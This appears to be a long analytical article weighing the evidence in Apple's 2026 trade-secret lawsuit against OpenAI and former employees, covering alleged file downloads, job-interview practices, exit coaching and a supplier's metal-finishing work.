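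Apple says it knows Liu ran the simulation on a Mac mini because that computer later synced with the MacBook through iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Apple asked for access to the Mac mini as well, since it would probably hold a fuller record of the simulation.

If Apple is right, this goes well beyond the complaint, because Apple identifies a particular file, a program, a month and a purpose that Liu himself stated. But one simulation can be far from a product, and Apple doesn't say which device the work was for or whether anyone at OpenAI changed a design because of it.

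Apple also quotes messages from about the same time in which Liu said his AI "agent" (an AI system that can operate other software) had learned to run LTspice and review the results. Apple argues that if an AI system learns from a trade secret, the result "may create irreversible and continually propagating uses" of that secret, in a passage 9to5Mac quoted from the filing.

How seriously to take Apple's warning depends on what "learned" means. An agent can read a file for one task and retain nothing afterwards. It can also save notes or a script, which someone can find and delete. If OpenAI had used records of the session to train a new model, removing the information could be very difficult, and the warning would make sense. But Liu's remark, as Apple reports it, is about an agent learning to use a simulator, a skill it could pick up from any circuit.

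Apple's allegation that Liu "and others at OpenAI" were well aware of his access to the storage is weaker. If those others include Liu's managers, it could greatly help Apple show that the company knew, or should have known, what he was doing. But it adds little if Apple means only Peng, who has been at OpenAI since April and knew about the access from the start.

Apple also says Liu used a tool at OpenAI that "has the same name" as one of Apple's internal engineering applications. In a passage Tsai quotes, John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, thought Apple was alleging that Liu had taken the application with him, but said he wasn't sure. Apple's wording is also consistent with Liu having written a new program and reused the name, or having found an unrelated tool with the same name.

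Ben Lovejoy of 9to5Mac, whom Tsai also quotes, thought the evidence looked damning and that OpenAI did not seem to be denying that it had used Apple's information. His second point is slightly overstated, because OpenAI did say the documents had nothing to do with Liu's job. But that was a brief answer to a specific allegation. If Liu told people he had run the simulation for development work, OpenAI will have to explain what he meant. Tsai commented that there seemed to be "a lot of evidence against Chang Liu, but Apple is suing OpenAI." Apple is suing both, but he is right that there is more evidence against Liu than against OpenAI.

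### The "restored" devices

Apple's last allegation based on the MacBook is that when Liu learned Apple was investigating him, he sent "instructions for destroying evidence" to an OpenAI colleague, who confirmed that she would comply.

According to Bot Mutiny, Judge Davila's order of 13 October recounts Apple's claim that in June 2026 Liu told Peng to have Apple-issued devices "restored" and then to "start using them" more. Restoring a Mac or an iPhone normally means erasing it and reinstalling its system software, and heavy use afterwards can overwrite traces that the erasure left behind. If Liu meant "restored" in this sense, the message looks like advice on destroying evidence.

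People also restore devices for ordinary reasons, such as clearing off personal data before handing one back, but the advice to keep using them fits that explanation badly. Apple says Liu already knew of its investigation in June. That matters most here, because someone who wipes a computer without knowing about any dispute may just be tidying up.

The defendants respond that Apple does not allege that Liu or Peng actually deleted or restored anything. This is a gap in Apple's case. Apple has a message proposing it and says Peng agreed, but if nobody acted on the message, the data should still be there. Even so, a jury could take a failed attempt to hide evidence as a sign that Liu thought he had done something wrong.

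### Liu's declaration and the experts

Liu has given the court his own account in a declaration, a written statement signed under penalty of perjury. The declaration covers device wiping and AI experiments, according to Bot Mutiny.

Liu filed his declaration in response to evidence that Apple submitted in September to support its request for a preliminary injunction. Apple's filing included declarations from five experts. The defendants asked Davila to strike two of them, by Daniel Roffman and Jude Runge, because they said Apple should have produced the material earlier. They also said that Roffman relied on evidence Apple already had and quoted Liu's messages selectively, according to The News International's *Apple's new evidence sparks pushback from OpenAI lawyers* (2026). If Davila kept Roffman's evidence, they wanted him to give equal weight to Liu's declaration, which covers the device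 activity and messages Apple cites against Liu.

The News International does not report what Liu admits or denies about them. He may describe the LTspice work as a trial of AI tools, not as the design of a product, but that is a guess based on the declaration's subject, "AI experiments". That defence would be only partial, because an engineer who tests a tool on a former employer's confidential schematic is still using the schematic, even if no product comes of it.

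The objection that Apple quotes selectively is worth taking seriously, because its case against Liu depends heavily on short extracts, several of which could read differently in context. OpenAI was also selective in the messages it published, which include none of the exchanges with Peng that Apple relies on.

The parties' forensic experts also reached different conclusions about Liu's devices, but both could be right. In Bot Mutiny's summary of the order, Apple's expert concluded that Liu used a trade-secret file in March, while the defendants' expert reported no evidence that he used one with any AI platform. LTspice is not an AI platform, so Liu could have run the simulation with Apple's schematic himself and let his agent practise on other circuits. The defence expert's finding would then counter Apple's warning about AI systems absorbing its secrets, but not its simpler claim that Liu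 used the file at work.

The defence expert's finding of no evidence does not show that nothing happened. The finding would be stronger if the expert had examined the Mac mini and the complete records of Liu's AI agent, and much weaker if the expert had seen only the MacBook. Davila declined to weigh the experts' competing findings about deletion at this stage, but he accepted Apple's argument that logs and metadata (records such as when someone opened a file) were at risk of being lost.

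### From Liu's computer to an OpenAI product

The two sides' accounts of Liu's access are closer than their language suggests. Apple says he got into its files after he left, and OpenAI says he opened files to help Apple employees. They disagree mainly about whether he had permission and why he wanted the files. The "LOL" message and the number of downloads favour Apple on both questions, at least until Liu's full messages are public.

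Apple has much less evidence that Liu used a file in his work, mainly the March simulation. It has so far only inferred that the files were used in an OpenAI product, based on his job and their value.

A resemblance between an OpenAI circuit and an Apple one wouldn't prove that Liu used Apple's files. He designed electrical systems for iPhones for eight years and would probably solve some problems in a similar way without opening them. Stronger evidence would be a match that his experience doesn't explain, such as the same arbitrary component value, or an error in Apple's schematic repeated in OpenAI's. An email in which Liu sent Apple's schematic to the speaker's designers would be stronger still.

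## What does Apple say Tang Tan and other interviewers did in job interviews?

Apple says OpenAI used job interviews to get secrets from people who still worked at Apple. It alleges that candidates studied confidential files beforehand, gave presentations about their work, faced questions about unreleased products and brought in Apple parts. OpenAI says these were ordinary interviews.

Apple had no representative at the interviews, and it quotes no recordings or notes of them. The messages it found on employees' laptops are good evidence of what OpenAI asked candidates to prepare and bring, but much weaker evidence of what the candidates revealed during the interviews.

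### The method Apple describes

Apple says OpenAI coaches candidates to study Apple's confidential engineering documents and internal presentations before their interviews. Apple quotes no instruction from OpenAI to do this. Its one detailed example is Liu helping Peng, which may have been a favour to a friend. MacRumors reported that in early August Apple added an allegation that another former employee had met Liu and Peng before her interview and discussed unannounced products with them. A meeting of three people looks a bit more organised, but Apple would still have to show that someone responsible for hiring knew about it.

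OpenAI also asks candidates for a "Technical Deep Dive", a presentation about their work with "slides (required)". Apple's evidence is more direct here because it quotes what appear to be written instructions, which call for "CAD/design artifacts" (CAD is software for drawing parts) and "prototypes". Candidates also have to explain how they select components, which design and simulation tools they use, and how they choose and work with vendors. Apple says nobody could do this in the detail OpenAI wants without revealing confidential information.

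But the words Apple quotes from these instructions don't mention Apple. Apple's lawyers wrote the phrase "from their recent work at Apple." The instructions read like a form OpenAI could send to a hardware engineer from any company. Elon Musk's AI company xAI has also alleged, in a separate lawsuit, that OpenAI typically asks candidates to present a past project, so OpenAI probably didn't invent the format for Apple's staff. OpenAI could still be asking for too much, because a prototype usually belongs to the engineer's employer unless the engineer built it at home.

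Apple says panels of interviewers used its code names and internal terms to ask candidates about its projects during interviews. Staff use a code name to discuss a product in development without saying what it is. An interviewer who knows the name can ask a precise question. Hearing it, the candidate can also tell that the interviewer is a fellow insider, and might be less careful as a result. Apple says that former employees such as Tan "know which questions will unlock more".

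Interviewers also asked candidates to bring "Actual parts" as "props" for "show and tell", according to Apple. It names these:

| Part, as Apple quotes it | What it is | Who asked for it, according to Apple |
|---|---|---|
| "Batteries" | Rechargeable packs, often shaped to fit one product | Tan and unnamed interviewers |
| "SIP" | A system-in-package: several chips and other components sealed into one module | Tan and unnamed interviewers |
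| "mlb" | The main logic board, which holds most of a device's important chips | Tan and unnamed interviewers |
| "shields" | Metal covers that fit over chips and block electrical interference | Tan and unnamed interviewers |
| "piece parts" | Single parts that a factory has not yet assembled into anything | Unnamed interviewers |
| "housings" | The outer cases of devices | Unnamed interviewers |
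| "BGs" | Back glass, the rear panel of a phone | Unnamed interviewers |

OpenAI wanted the housings and back glass "in different colours". Anyone can see the colour of a phone on sale, so the parts would be secret only if they came from an unreleased product or were in a colour Apple hadn't announced.

One candidate was surprised to learn that others had brought Apple parts to their interviews. He wrote that he "didn't know we could take those from the office" (this appears in the complaint's introduction as "didn't even know"). His remark is the closest Apple comes to showing that candidates brought anything. Apple doesn't say how he knew about the others or identify a specific part that someone brought to a specific interview.

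His surprise suggests he thought Apple's rules forbade it. That would help Apple show that candidates were breaking a duty to their employer, but it wouldn't make the parts secret. An old logic board in an office drawer, for example, is Apple's property, but it isn't secret if anyone can take the same board out of a second-hand iPhone.

### What Apple attributes to Tan himself

Apple makes three specific allegations about Tan's own conduct in interviews:

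- He used a project code name to ask "What's the plan[?]" for an unannounced product.
- He told a woman who worked at Apple to "bring some parts [she] worked on". He suggested batteries, systems-in-package, logic boards and shields, and said it might "be good to show" them to other interviewers.
- He asked a candidate about a highly confidential project. Hours earlier, that candidate had started taking screenshots of files about it and downloading them.

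Apple attributes the coaching and the presentation instructions to OpenAI in general. It's inconsistent about who requested "Actual parts", naming Tan in one place and "OpenAI interviewers" in another. *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage* (Forlini, 2026) lists requests for CAD designs, prototypes and supplier information among Tan's tactics, but Apple doesn't say that Tan made those requests. The difference matters because Tan is himself a defendant and isn't automatically liable for what a recruiter put in a form.

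"What's the plan[?]" is the most damaging of the three because it concerns Apple's future rather than the candidate's past. Apple added the question mark in brackets, so it is presumably quoting something written, but it isn't clear whose words these are. They could come from a message Tan sent or from a candidate's account of what Tan asked, which would be weaker evidence.

Liu also told Peng that another candidate had "fumbled" Tan's questions about a secret project. This evidence is second-hand, but it suggests that Tan did ask such questions and that people at OpenAI knew to expect them.

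The screenshots look bad because of their timing. Screenshots and downloads suggest that the candidate wanted copies, since he could have refreshed his memory by just reading the files. Apple doesn't say that Tan or anyone else at OpenAI told him to make them, or that he showed them to anyone. It also doesn't explain how it knows what Tan asked. The overlap between the files and the questions is less striking if this was the candidate's main project, since most interviewers would ask about it.

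Apple calls this "an established pattern", but its complaint gives only one example with screenshots. MacRumors reports that in August Apple again described a former employee who took screenshots of documents about an unannounced product before an interview. This may well be the same person.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's lawyers said in their motion to dismiss that Tan had followed industry-wide recruiting standards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Asks Judge to Toss Apple’s Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026). They accused Apple of relying on "ordinary conduct stripped of context" and of suing to make up for its difficulty competing for staff.

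MacRumors reported that OpenAI supported the motion with its interview guide, some text messages and a public website that lists Apple code names. OpenAI argued that the innocent explanation for Tan's conduct was "at least equally plausible" as Apple's.

The interview guide may be the most useful of these exhibits to OpenAI. If OpenAI gives the same guide to every hardware candidate, that supports the claim that Apple's employees got no special treatment. A warning in the guide against sharing confidential information would help OpenAI even more. It's unclear whether the guide contains one, because MacRumors mentions the guide without quoting it, and OpenAI didn't mention such a warning in its public statement of 3 August.

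Apple says it has seen no evidence that the defendants took steps to prevent improper disclosure in interviews. In another paragraph it says only that it has seen no sign they "meaningfully tried" to, which would allow for a routine warning that Apple considers worthless. The presentation instructions that Apple quotes may come from the guide. If so, Apple's lawyers had at least part of the guide when they wrote this, and a prominent warning in it would make their statement look careless. A jury might still give a confidentiality warning little weight if the same document asked for prototypes.

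In its August statement, OpenAI said Tan "has always been clear with the team" that they must not use other companies' confidential information. Written instructions from Tan that predate the lawsuit would help support that claim. But Channel Insider's *OpenAI Releases Records Disputing Apple’s Trade-Secret Account* reports that OpenAI published no messages to support its denial about Tan. The messages it did publish are between Liu and his former Apple colleagues, and are not about how OpenAI interviews people.

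Tan could have learned a code name from the website that lists them, but that wouldn't explain why he asked an Apple employee about the plan for a product Apple hadn't announced.

OpenAI argues that Tan asked for parts from consumer products that are "widely available and in the public domain", 9to5Mac reported. He could have had an innocent reason to ask, since an engineer who spent two years on a battery can explain it better with the battery in her hand. So Apple's reply that nobody needs "show and tell" for products in the shops isn't very convincing.

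The fragments of Tan's message that Apple quotes don't show whether the parts had to come from products already on sale. If Tan set that limit, Apple left out the most important part of the message. Otherwise, OpenAI's lawyers may have added a limit that the candidate never saw. The full message should show whether Tan included it.

In its reply brief of 26 August, OpenAI argued that Apple had inferred disclosure from these events without showing that it happened. In passages that 9to5Mac quoted, OpenAI said Apple had turned a request for parts into "assumed receipt of confidential information", and that "Pre-interview downloading becomes assumed disclosure during the interview". This is a fair description of Apple's evidence, since the complaint doesn't identify any technical fact that a candidate gave an interviewer. But Apple may not have needed to identify one in July, before it could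 see any of OpenAI's records.

"At least equally plausible" was also an odd phrase for OpenAI to choose. Apple replied that, under Ninth Circuit precedent, a case goes forward when both sides offer a plausible explanation, MacRumors reported. The phrase would help OpenAI much more at trial, where Apple has to prove that its version is more likely than not and would lose if a jury found the two versions equally likely.

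### Where a fair question ends

Companies are generally free to ask candidates about their past work. The law professor Orly Lobel said in Daily Journal's *Apple-OpenAI dispute puts hiring practices under trade secrets microscope* (2026) that employees would struggle to get outside offers if they couldn't talk about their experience. She said a company crosses the line when it seeks a former employer's secret materials or asks questions "calculated to elicit proprietary information rather than transferable expertise".

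Suppose the kettle engineer interviews at the rival firm while still in her old job. If the interviewer asks how she chooses a thermostat, that tests her skill. Asking her to bring a kettle she worked on and talk about its hinge is probably fine too, if the kettle is already on sale. But if the interviewer asks her to bring the thermostat from next year's kettle, the interviewer is asking for something the public can't get, and knows she has no right to hand it over.

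A harder question would be "Which thermostats did you reject for that kettle, and why?" Buying the kettle wouldn't tell you the answer. So even if every part in these interviews came from a product anyone could buy, candidates might still have shared information that wasn't public. A candidate could show a battery from a phone that millions of people own, then explain which designs failed, which supplier solved the problem and what it charged.

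The presentation instructions fall somewhere in this middle ground. A candidate could answer a question about "Vendor selection" by describing how to compare suppliers, or by naming the ones Apple uses. A careful candidate could probably give a good talk without revealing a secret, but OpenAI would have reason to expect that a nervous one who badly wanted the job might reveal one.

Elizabeth Rowe, another law professor, told Daily Journal that a court would ask whether the candidate understood that the information was confidential, and whether the interviewer knew that answering meant breaking a duty. Tan worked under Apple's confidentiality rules for 24 years and signed the IPA himself, so it would be hard for him to claim he didn't know what candidates had promised.

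The IPA also makes Tan's position worse than that of an interviewer who never worked at Apple. Apple claims he broke the agreement simply by using its confidential information in interviews. On that theory, a question that Tan needed confidential knowledge to ask could be a breach even if the candidate refused to answer it.

OpenAI has accused Apple of something similar. Its November countersuit alleges that a former OpenAI employee presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple staff, apparently at Apple's request, according to Human Resources Director's *OpenAI fires back at Apple with trade secrets countersuit* (2026). Apple denies the counterclaims. The two situations aren't identical, since OpenAI also says this man copied dozens of its documents. But OpenAI will find it awkward to argue that asking people about a competitor's unreleased products is harmless.

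### Evidence that could decide between the two accounts

Lobel told Daily Journal that an improper interview question is "powerful evidence of intent", but that Apple generally has to show more than curiosity or aggressive questioning. It will want proof that specific information was passed on, kept or used. She said device records, messages, interview notes and the timing of OpenAI's development work could matter.

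OpenAI's interview notes may be the most revealing evidence, since interviewers often write up each candidate for colleagues who weren't there. Comments that a candidate explained trade-offs clearly and seemed easy to work with would support OpenAI's account, but the company would find it very hard to explain notes recording the battery capacity of an unreleased iPhone.

The date of each code name could also help show how Tan learned it. Tan left Apple in March 2024, according to Forlini. If Apple named a project after that, he must have found the name somewhere public or heard it from someone with inside knowledge. Apple knows when it created each name, and it should be possible to check when the website listed it.

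The simplest test for the parts is whether each product was on sale on the day of the interview. Forensic experts can look for copies of the screenshots outside Apple's systems, and recruiters' messages should show whether anyone told the candidate what Tan would ask. Comparing these interviews with the ones OpenAI gave hardware engineers from other companies would also help. If OpenAI asked all of them to bring parts and prototypes, Apple's claim that it built the process around Apple's secrets would look weaker, though those other companies might then have complaints of their own.

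The candidates could testify about what they said and brought to the interviews, but anyone who admitted revealing an Apple secret would also be admitting to breaching the IPA. Some will therefore have a strong reason to describe their interviews as harmless.

Apple has become more specific since August, when OpenAI complained that Apple hadn't identified any secrets. By 1 December, Apple was alleging that OpenAI stole 481 of them (Dent, 2026, *Apple claims in court filing that OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets*). It is unclear how many of these, if any, Apple connects to an interview. If OpenAI's notes of an interview contain even one of them, Apple would be able to link a question to a secret, which its complaint does not do.

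## Who else does Apple say took information, and how does it say leavers avoided its exit checks?

More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and Apple has sued two of them. Within a week of filing the lawsuit, Apple's lawyers had written to about 40 of them, telling them to preserve documents and messages and demanding meetings, according to The Irish Times' *Apple targets dozens of OpenAI employees with legal letters* (2026). Lawyers also send such letters to possible witnesses, so getting one doesn't mean Apple is accusing that person.

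Apart from Liu, Tan and Peng, the July complaint individually describes as many as four people, all in connection with job interviews: a man who "fumbled" Tan's questions, a candidate who took screenshots, a woman Tan asked to bring parts, and a man who was surprised that others had brought parts. The woman could be Peng, and the other three could be the same man. This is thin support for Apple's claim to have found misconduct across "seniority levels, technical disciplines, and departments", though Apple says its examples are only the "tip of the iceberg".

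### Emails to personal accounts

Apple says other employees who went to OpenAI emailed confidential information to their personal accounts "on their way out the door", including engineering data, manufacturing documents and "AI-related materials". It doesn't say how many people did this, when, or what any one file contained. The only person it names is Tan, who allegedly emailed himself internal summaries of the consumer electronics industry and information about suppliers.

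Apple says people sent these emails at "OpenAI's instruction or for its benefit". If OpenAI told recruits to send themselves files, it took part in taking them. But an engineer might have done it on her own initiative, hoping the files would be useful in her new job. In that case OpenAI may have known nothing about it, and Apple would probably have to show that the files reached the company or that she used them there. Apple says it learned of the practice from messages on work laptops, but it quotes none in which OpenAI gives this instruction.

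Apple should be able to prove that the emails exist, because company mail systems normally keep a record of them, but it will find it harder to prove why they were sent. People who are leaving a job email themselves payslips and performance reviews, and some keep a presentation they are proud of. The IPA forbids leavers from taking any document or copy that contains Apple's proprietary information, so an engineer who kept such a presentation as a souvenir could have broken her contract without meaning to help OpenAI. But Apple's contract claims in this case are only against Liu and Tan.

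OpenAI made a similar allegation to the court on 14 October, about a man who joined it from Apple and returned to Apple after six months. It alleges that he sent more than a hundred confidential files about at least one unreleased device to personal accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Sent Files Before Rejoining Apple* (2026). He allegedly sent some of them just after midnight in Singapore on 2 June, his last day. Apple replied that, as of 12 October, it had been unable to find any confidential OpenAI information.

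OpenAI's allegation is as unproven as Apple's but far more specific. It gives the number of files, a date and a list of subjects, from supplier information to reports on how to coat and seal components. Apple has its own mail records, so it could presumably have given similar details in July. It may have withheld them because its investigation was still going on or because the complaint was public.

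### The eleven people in the August filing

On 3 August Apple asked the court for early discovery and said its investigation had found at least 11 more former employees. Reports differ on what Apple thinks these people did. Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* says Apple has reason to believe that they kept or used its proprietary information when they left. Engadget's *Apple claims that even more ex-employees may have given trade secrets* (2026) describes them as people who may have taken part in the alleged conduct or only witnessed it.

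Press accounts such as ICTbusiness' *Apple Escalated Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describe what only two people did: the one who met Liu and Peng before Peng's interview, and the one who took screenshots before an interview.

Apple also said that "multiple" former employees now at OpenAI contacted it after it sued about returning work devices they had kept. It's unclear whether they are among the 11.

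These calls about devices may be the firmest new evidence in the filing, because the information comes from the employees themselves. They apparently broke Apple's rule about returning devices, but that doesn't show whether they opened anything. A laptop can sit unused for a year, though a forensic examination can often show when someone last used it. The calls are also slightly awkward for Apple, since it evidently hadn't recovered these devices when the employees left.

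Apple had a reason to count generously, because it wanted early discovery and argued that the number of people who might be involved helped show good cause for it. It also called the situation "misappropriation at the organizational level". Eleven people plus Liu and Tan make up about 3 per cent of the former Apple employees at OpenAI, so the number alone doesn't support that phrase, though evidence that managers had asked for the information would.

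OpenAI dismissed the new claims on the same day as "vague accusations about other former employees" and predicted that Apple would keep making them. "Vague" is fair for most of the 11, at least as the press has described them. Claims Journal reported that OpenAI's motion to dismiss accused Apple of recasting "benign, lawful conduct of former employees" as theft. According to the same report, the motion also said that in many instances those employees had been helping Apple at Apple's request. The messages OpenAI has published support this only for Liu.

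A more promising defence for the others is that some kept Apple's files unintentionally. The Information reported that some former employees received letters before the lawsuit saying they had confidential Apple material. People familiar with the matter told the publication that many had access because of an Apple policy. Apple had removed them from most of its systems when they resigned, but they could still open files that colleagues had shared with them earlier.

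This fits OpenAI's argument in court about iCloud accounts and leftover access. OpenAI says former employees were "not aware of their latent access", according to Axios' *OpenAI moves to dismiss Apple's trade secret lawsuit* (2026). Cult of Mac reported that OpenAI also suggested syncing Liu didn't know about could explain his downloads. Such ignorance is hard to believe of someone who joked about his access, though much easier to believe of an engineer who never looked in an old shared folder. It also can't explain why someone emailed herself a file or kept a laptop.

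A judge in the same federal court drew a similar distinction in Apple's earlier suit against the chip start-up Rivos and several former Apple engineers. According to the law firm Proskauer, the court separated employees who transferred confidential information shortly before joining Rivos from those who simply continued to have access to it. If Apple's 11 people include both kinds, the total is weak evidence of how much anyone deliberately took. The October agreement should help to tell them apart because, according to The Dispute Index, it requires the defendants to give Apple's expert images of employees' devices and accounts that hold Apple information.

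### What Apple knew in February

Apple was pursuing people other than Liu and Tan five months before it sued. On 23 February its outside lawyer, Gabriel Gross, emailed OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, about former Apple employees "retaining" confidential information. Gross also contacted one of those employees, a Mr Wang, who promptly called him and offered to cooperate. Gross then wrote to thank Wang for the call but sent the message to Chang by mistake.

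Chang had never spoken to Gross. He asked Apple's in-house lawyers whether this man really represented them, and two days later they confirmed that he did. OpenAI published the emails in August, and they don't quite match either company's account:

- Apple's complaint says OpenAI "never responded" to its February letter. Chang did write to Apple that evening, although he wrote about the phantom phone call and not about Apple's concerns.
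- OpenAI says Apple told it that it was "resolving any issues". In the email, Gross used those words to describe what Wang had offered to help with. He didn't say that Apple considered the whole matter to be in hand.

Apple hasn't sued Wang in this case, and the published emails don't show what he had kept or why. His quick offer of help suggests that someone can have Apple's files without hiding them.

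### The exit checklist

Apple says OpenAI coached its recruits on how to leave Apple. Its main example is the "Need to Know" document on exit procedures, which Apple intended for its managers. Apple alleges that Tan and his colleagues shared it with recruits before they gave notice, so that they knew which forensic and security checks to expect.

People at OpenAI called it "a checklist that Tang put together". Apple says it is "clearly an internal Apple document". Both descriptions could be partly true if Tan turned Apple's document into his own list, and a list he wrote from memory would look less serious than a copied file. Apple seems unsure how he got the document, since it alleges that he "improperly retained or obtained" it. If he obtained it after he left, somebody at Apple probably gave it to him.

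OpenAI says Tan kept the document to help ensure that new hires complied with Apple's security procedures, 9to5Mac reported. This is somewhat plausible, since a company that hires hundreds of people from a secretive competitor would want them to return every laptop, and a list of what to return would help. OpenAI could support its account by producing the messages sent with the checklist, especially if they told recruits to follow it.

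But the explanation relies on Tan having had an internal Apple document after he left. The IPA prohibits that if the document contains proprietary information, even if he meant to help. OpenAI's lawyers might reply that they were only answering the complaint as written, and that moving to dismiss it doesn't mean admitting its allegations. The explanation also doesn't show why recruits would need a document for managers when Apple itself tells leavers what they have to return. And if the recruits who kept their work devices had received the checklist, it didn't get them to return those devices.

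### The "dreaded walk out"

Apple says departing employees normally work for another two weeks after giving notice, but in a "walk out" it removes them promptly. It alleges that OpenAI advised recruits on how to avoid a walk out and told them not to say where they were going. Apple says Tan in particular told recruits to keep their destination quiet, so that they could stay at Apple for as long as possible.

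Apple fears that someone who has already accepted a job with a competitor will spend those two weeks reading or copying secrets. It made the same argument when it sued Di Liu, another former employee, who had left for Snap, which makes augmented-reality glasses. Apple (2025) said he waited nearly two weeks after receiving Snap's offer before he resigned, didn't disclose where he was going, and took thousands of documents from Apple's storage. Apple said it would not have let him keep his access "had he told the truth".

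So Apple relies partly on what leavers tell it when deciding how quickly to cut off their access. That explains why Apple treats silence as a security problem, but it doesn't make silence wrongful. Workers in California can generally keep a new job private, and the passages of the IPA that Apple quotes require employees to protect its information but don't require them to announce their plans. An engineer may dread being walked out because she would lose two weeks' pay, miss a share vesting date, or have no chance to say goodbye. Lying in response to a direct question from Apple would look worse than declining to answer, but the complaint alleges only that OpenAI told people not to disclose their plans.

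### Signing papers at the exit interview

Apple quotes OpenAI as telling recruits that they "won't sign anything at the exit interview", and that if Apple's staff "do ask you to sign anything", they should let OpenAI know "asap". Apple presents this as coaching in how to evade its procedures.

The first fragment could be an order to refuse or a prediction, as in "you won't have to sign anything, but tell us if they do ask". The word "do" in the second fragment fits a prediction better, though nobody outside the case can be sure without the full message. A cautious employer's lawyer would also want to hear about a document "asap", in case it contained restrictions on the new job.

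The IPA continues to bind people after they leave Apple, even if they decline to sign the company's confidentiality reminder. But if they decline, Apple lacks a signed, dated record of the reminder, which would be useful against anyone who later claimed to have misunderstood.

### Is there a pattern?

Apple calls OpenAI's conduct "knowing and deliberate" partly because of the sharing of Apple's exit procedures, which it says helps people avoid scrutiny. It also says the coaching is working, and that people leaving for OpenAI have recently ignored Apple's security staff, skipped exit reviews and failed to give two weeks' notice.

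The last of these fits badly with the rest. Apple accuses OpenAI of helping people keep their access during their two weeks' notice, but also complains that people are leaving without serving notice. Someone who leaves on the day she resigns avoids questions, but she also loses two weeks of access to Apple's files. Different people may have avoided scrutiny in different ways, but that would make it harder to argue that they were all following the same advice.

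Apple found messages about the coaching on laptops it had issued to employees, so at least some of the people OpenAI supposedly taught to avoid detection left evidence there. That looks more like casual advice between former colleagues than a disciplined cover-up. But Apple can read only what people left behind, so anyone more careful would be missing from its evidence.

Apple could test the pattern with its personnel records, which should show how many people who left for OpenAI skipped an exit interview or gave no notice, and how often people who left for other companies did the same. The complaint gives neither figure, and Liu is the only person it names as having ignored Apple's exit procedures.

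## What does Apple say OpenAI obtained through Apple's suppliers?

Apple also accuses OpenAI of getting secrets from companies that Apple still works with. The July complaint covers this in only five paragraphs (79 to 83), but they include Apple's most direct claim that someone used a secret rather than just taking it. Apple says one of its partners carried out a secret metal-finishing process for OpenAI, wrongly believing that Apple had agreed.

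### Apple's processes in other companies' factories

Apple relies on other companies to make its products, so it has to share some of its manufacturing secrets with them. Apple says it strictly limits how suppliers can use the machines it designs for their factories. A supplier might run one of these machines every day and still have no right to use it for another customer.

Apple protects such processes with confidentiality clauses, which bar a supplier from telling others how a process works, and use restrictions, which bar it from running the process for anyone else. A use restriction applies even if the other customer never learns the steps. Apple says its agreements with the metal-finishing partner include both, and that the partner may not use certain facilities for anyone but Apple.

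A supplier can break a use restriction without misusing a trade secret. If the partner gave an OpenAI part an ordinary polish in a room reserved for Apple, Apple might have a complaint against the partner but no obvious trade-secret claim against OpenAI. To win on this point, Apple has to show that the partner used steps that belonged to Apple and that other metal finishers didn't generally know.

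### The metal-finishing process

An aluminium case usually comes out of the cutting machine dull and covered in tool marks. A manufacturer may blast it with fine beads, polish it, and then pass a current through it in an acid bath to grow a hard layer that can hold dye. Small changes in the beads, the bath or the order of the steps can change how the metal looks and feels. A competitor can legally buy an iPhone and try to match its finish, but finding the right process may take many attempts.

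Apple doesn't say whether its process includes any of these steps. It says the process has several steps and helps to "define the look and feel of Apple products". The partner works with Apple on industrial design and "experimentation", so it sounds more like a workshop that tries out finishes than a factory that makes millions of cases.

Apple says OpenAI had this partner perform the process for OpenAI's benefit and received the resulting products. It says Tan and other former Apple executives at OpenAI knew about the restrictions on the partner. It also says that it never gave OpenAI or io permission, and that "OpenAI and its cohorts" misled the partner into thinking Apple had. OpenAI had no device on sale when Apple sued, so the "products" were presumably prototypes or samples.

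Apple repeated the allegation in its August reply to the motion to dismiss, according to iGeeksBlog's *Apple fires back at OpenAI’s bid to dismiss its trade secret lawsuit*. Press reports on the later filings don't name the partner or give its side.

The complaint leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the claim:

- **The partner's name and location.** Apple argues that the DTSA covers attempts to get secrets from its "trusted overseas suppliers", because OpenAI and io are American companies that acted in the United States. But Apple makes the same argument about Liu, whom it doesn't accuse of approaching any supplier, so this is a poor clue to where the partner is.
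- **The date.** If io ordered the work before OpenAI bought it, Apple would need its argument that OpenAI already controlled io.
- **Who spoke to whom.** Apple says that Tan knew of the restrictions, but not that he contacted the partner or knew about the order. It isn't even definite about which company was responsible, alleging that OpenAI acted "on its own or with or through its partner io".
- **What the partner made.** One sample that OpenAI looked at and rejected would matter much less than the finished case of a product it plans to sell.

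Apple has a good reason to leave out the supplier's name, since it claims the identities of its specialist suppliers as trade secrets. That doesn't explain why it neither dates nor describes the conversation. Apple's limited view of OpenAI may explain many of the gaps elsewhere in its case, but one party to this conversation was Apple's own partner.

The partner is probably also the source of the story, because it would know best what it had believed about Apple's permission. Apple doesn't say so, and it quotes no messages about the episode, although it quotes many about interviews and exits. If the partner did tell Apple, a court should treat its account with some care, because a company that has just broken its contract with a very large customer has good reason to say that somebody misled it.

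"Misled" could also mean several things. Suppose the kettle engineer, now at the rival firm, visits a workshop that brushes steel for her old employer. If she says "they're happy for you to do the same finish for us" and knows that they aren't, she is lying. If she hands over a kettle and asks for something similar, the workshop may use the old recipe without asking anyone. Or the workshop's owner may have taken orders from her for ten years and assume that this one is allowed too. Apple's wording suggests something close to the lie, but Apple doesn't quote what anyone said.

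### Did OpenAI learn the steps?

Apple says OpenAI "accessed, exploited, and used" its metal-finishing techniques, but the only way it describes OpenAI doing this is by having the partner do the work. OpenAI could have received a finished piece of metal without learning how the partner produced the finish.

This might give OpenAI a defence. The DTSA's definition of wrongful use refers to how a defendant acquired "knowledge of the trade secret", and OpenAI could argue that it never had that knowledge. Apple could answer that Tan or another former executive already knew the process from Apple and had a duty to keep it secret. It could also argue that a company that knowingly orders a secret process is using it, even if someone else operates the machine. The second answer seems fair to me, but Apple's case would be stronger if it could name someone at OpenAI who knew the steps.

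OpenAI may also dispute who owns these techniques. Apple says it developed them itself over many years. But if the partner worked out some of the steps during their experiments, ownership may depend on a contract that isn't public. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to spell out in supplier agreements who owns customer-specific processes and know-how that the two sides develop together.

### OpenAI's response

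OpenAI's most specific answer is procedural. In its 26 August brief, it argued that the metal-finishing allegation amounts to a fraud claim and doesn't meet Rule 9(b)'s requirements, iClarified reported. This federal rule requires anyone who alleges fraud to describe the circumstances in detail. Courts generally expect them to identify the false statement, who made it, when and where, and why it was false.

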